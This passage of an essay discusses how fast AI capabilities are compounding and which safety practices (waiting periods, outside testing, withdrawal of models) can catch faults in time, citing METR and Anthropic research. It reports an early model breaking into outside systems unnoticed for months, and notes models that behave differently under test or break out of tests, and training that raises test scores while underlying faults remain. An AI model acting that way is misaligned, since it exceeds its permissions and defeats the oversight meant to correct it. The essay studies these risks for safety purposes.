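Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a law to slow the rounds down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Testers would then have time to find a fault in the model before it can affect the next one. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 46 per cent in 60 days and 77 per cent in 90.

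Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly faults come to light. A jailbreak may take a day to find. But an incident at Anthropic, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, went unnoticed for about seven months. At the same rate, horizons would grow almost fourfold in that time. A harm like that of leaded petrol would take longer to come to light than any waiting period.

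AI is also shortening the rounds by helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI's contribution probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If the pace doubled again, a 90-day wait would cover as much progress as 180 days do now.

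These figures support Yudkowsky's view that time is short, but not his expectation of a sudden jump. A steady trend gives developers a series of slightly weaker systems to learn from, as Christiano expects. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it down.

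### Whether corrections carry over to new situations

Yudkowsky's third step and Christiano's reply both depend on how far safety training generalises. Anthropic published some direct evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents and stories about how an AI should behave also helped.

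When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved, but it did no better on separate audits. This is close to what Wentworth predicts, since the visible problem shrank while the underlying one remained. However, the underlying problem was not hidden from everyone, because the audits revealed it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

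Together, these findings show that safety training sometimes carries over, but not reliably. They concern models that developers could still test and correct. Yudkowsky's argument is about the step to a model that developers could no longer correct, and the evidence about that step is only indirect.

### What each safety practice is meant to secure

Developers and lawmakers have several ways of making the loop safer. Each protects a different assumption, so one cannot simply replace another.

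| Practice | Assumption it protects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model to a few users first | One round can do only limited harm | The harm appears only on a large scale, or a few users are enough to cause it |
| Testing before internal use | Early mistakes happen where they are harmless | The model behaves differently in tests, or breaks out of them |
| Testing by outsiders | Somebody notices the fault | Outsiders share the developer's blind spots, or lack access |
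| Waiting periods | Corrections come before the next round | The fault takes longer to appear than the wait lasts |
| Withdrawing a model | The developer can return to the earlier state | Others have copies, or the harm is already permanent |

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra to expand its tests because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026). It released the model less than four weeks after that report, on 3 September. The delay gave the company time to look for faults, but a few weeks of testing cannot reveal a harm that takes months to develop.

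Outside testers may see evidence that they cannot share with the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. That is a legitimate concern, but without that evidence other researchers cannot check METR's reasoning or notice what it may have missed.

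A company can withdraw an AI model only while it alone holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can run it. When OpenAI delayed releasing a model for free download in July 2025, its head, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Publishing weights is irreversible, but it is a trap only if the model can do lasting harm. Nobody can be certain of this on the day of release, so a company that publishes weights has to find the serious faults beforehand, whereas one that keeps them can correct some faults later.

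### What would count as evidence

Developers could test Christiano's view by listing the faults they expect in a stronger model before training it, using only experiments on weaker models, and then comparing the list with the faults they find. If the predictions held through several large increases in ability, this would be good evidence that developers can learn what they need to know from early experiments. If serious faults kept appearing without warning, this would support Yudkowsky's view. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would also support it if experiments on GPT-6 Astra had shown no sign of them.

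Testing Wentworth's claim about hidden problems requires a different experiment. One team could train a fault into a model, and a second team could then give the model the usual safety training without knowing what the fault is. Correction would have worked if the training removed the fault, but Wentworth would be right about that method if the fault remained and had become harder to find.

Developers can estimate how many faults nobody has found. Suppose a developer finds 20 faults in a model, and outside testers working independently find 15, including 10 of the developer's. The testers found half of the developer's faults, so they probably found about half of all faults. That suggests a total of about 30, five of which both teams missed. The true number is higher if some faults are hard for everyone to see, as with the medieval lord. Because the method can underestimate in this way, a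 high estimate would be strong evidence against relying on tests, but a low one would be only weak reassurance.

For low-stakes alignment, the most useful measurement is the delay between a harmful action and its correction. If developers published this delay for every incident, others could see whether it was shrinking as fast as the models were improving. If it stayed at several months while the models' abilities doubled every three or four months, the stakes would be rising.

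The absence of disasters is the hardest evidence to interpret. After 50 releases without an irreversible disaster, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk per release was below about 6 per cent. This estimate assumes that the releases were equally risky, but each new model is meant to be more capable than the last. And if Yudkowsky is right, people would see the same clean record until the release that caused an irreversible disaster.
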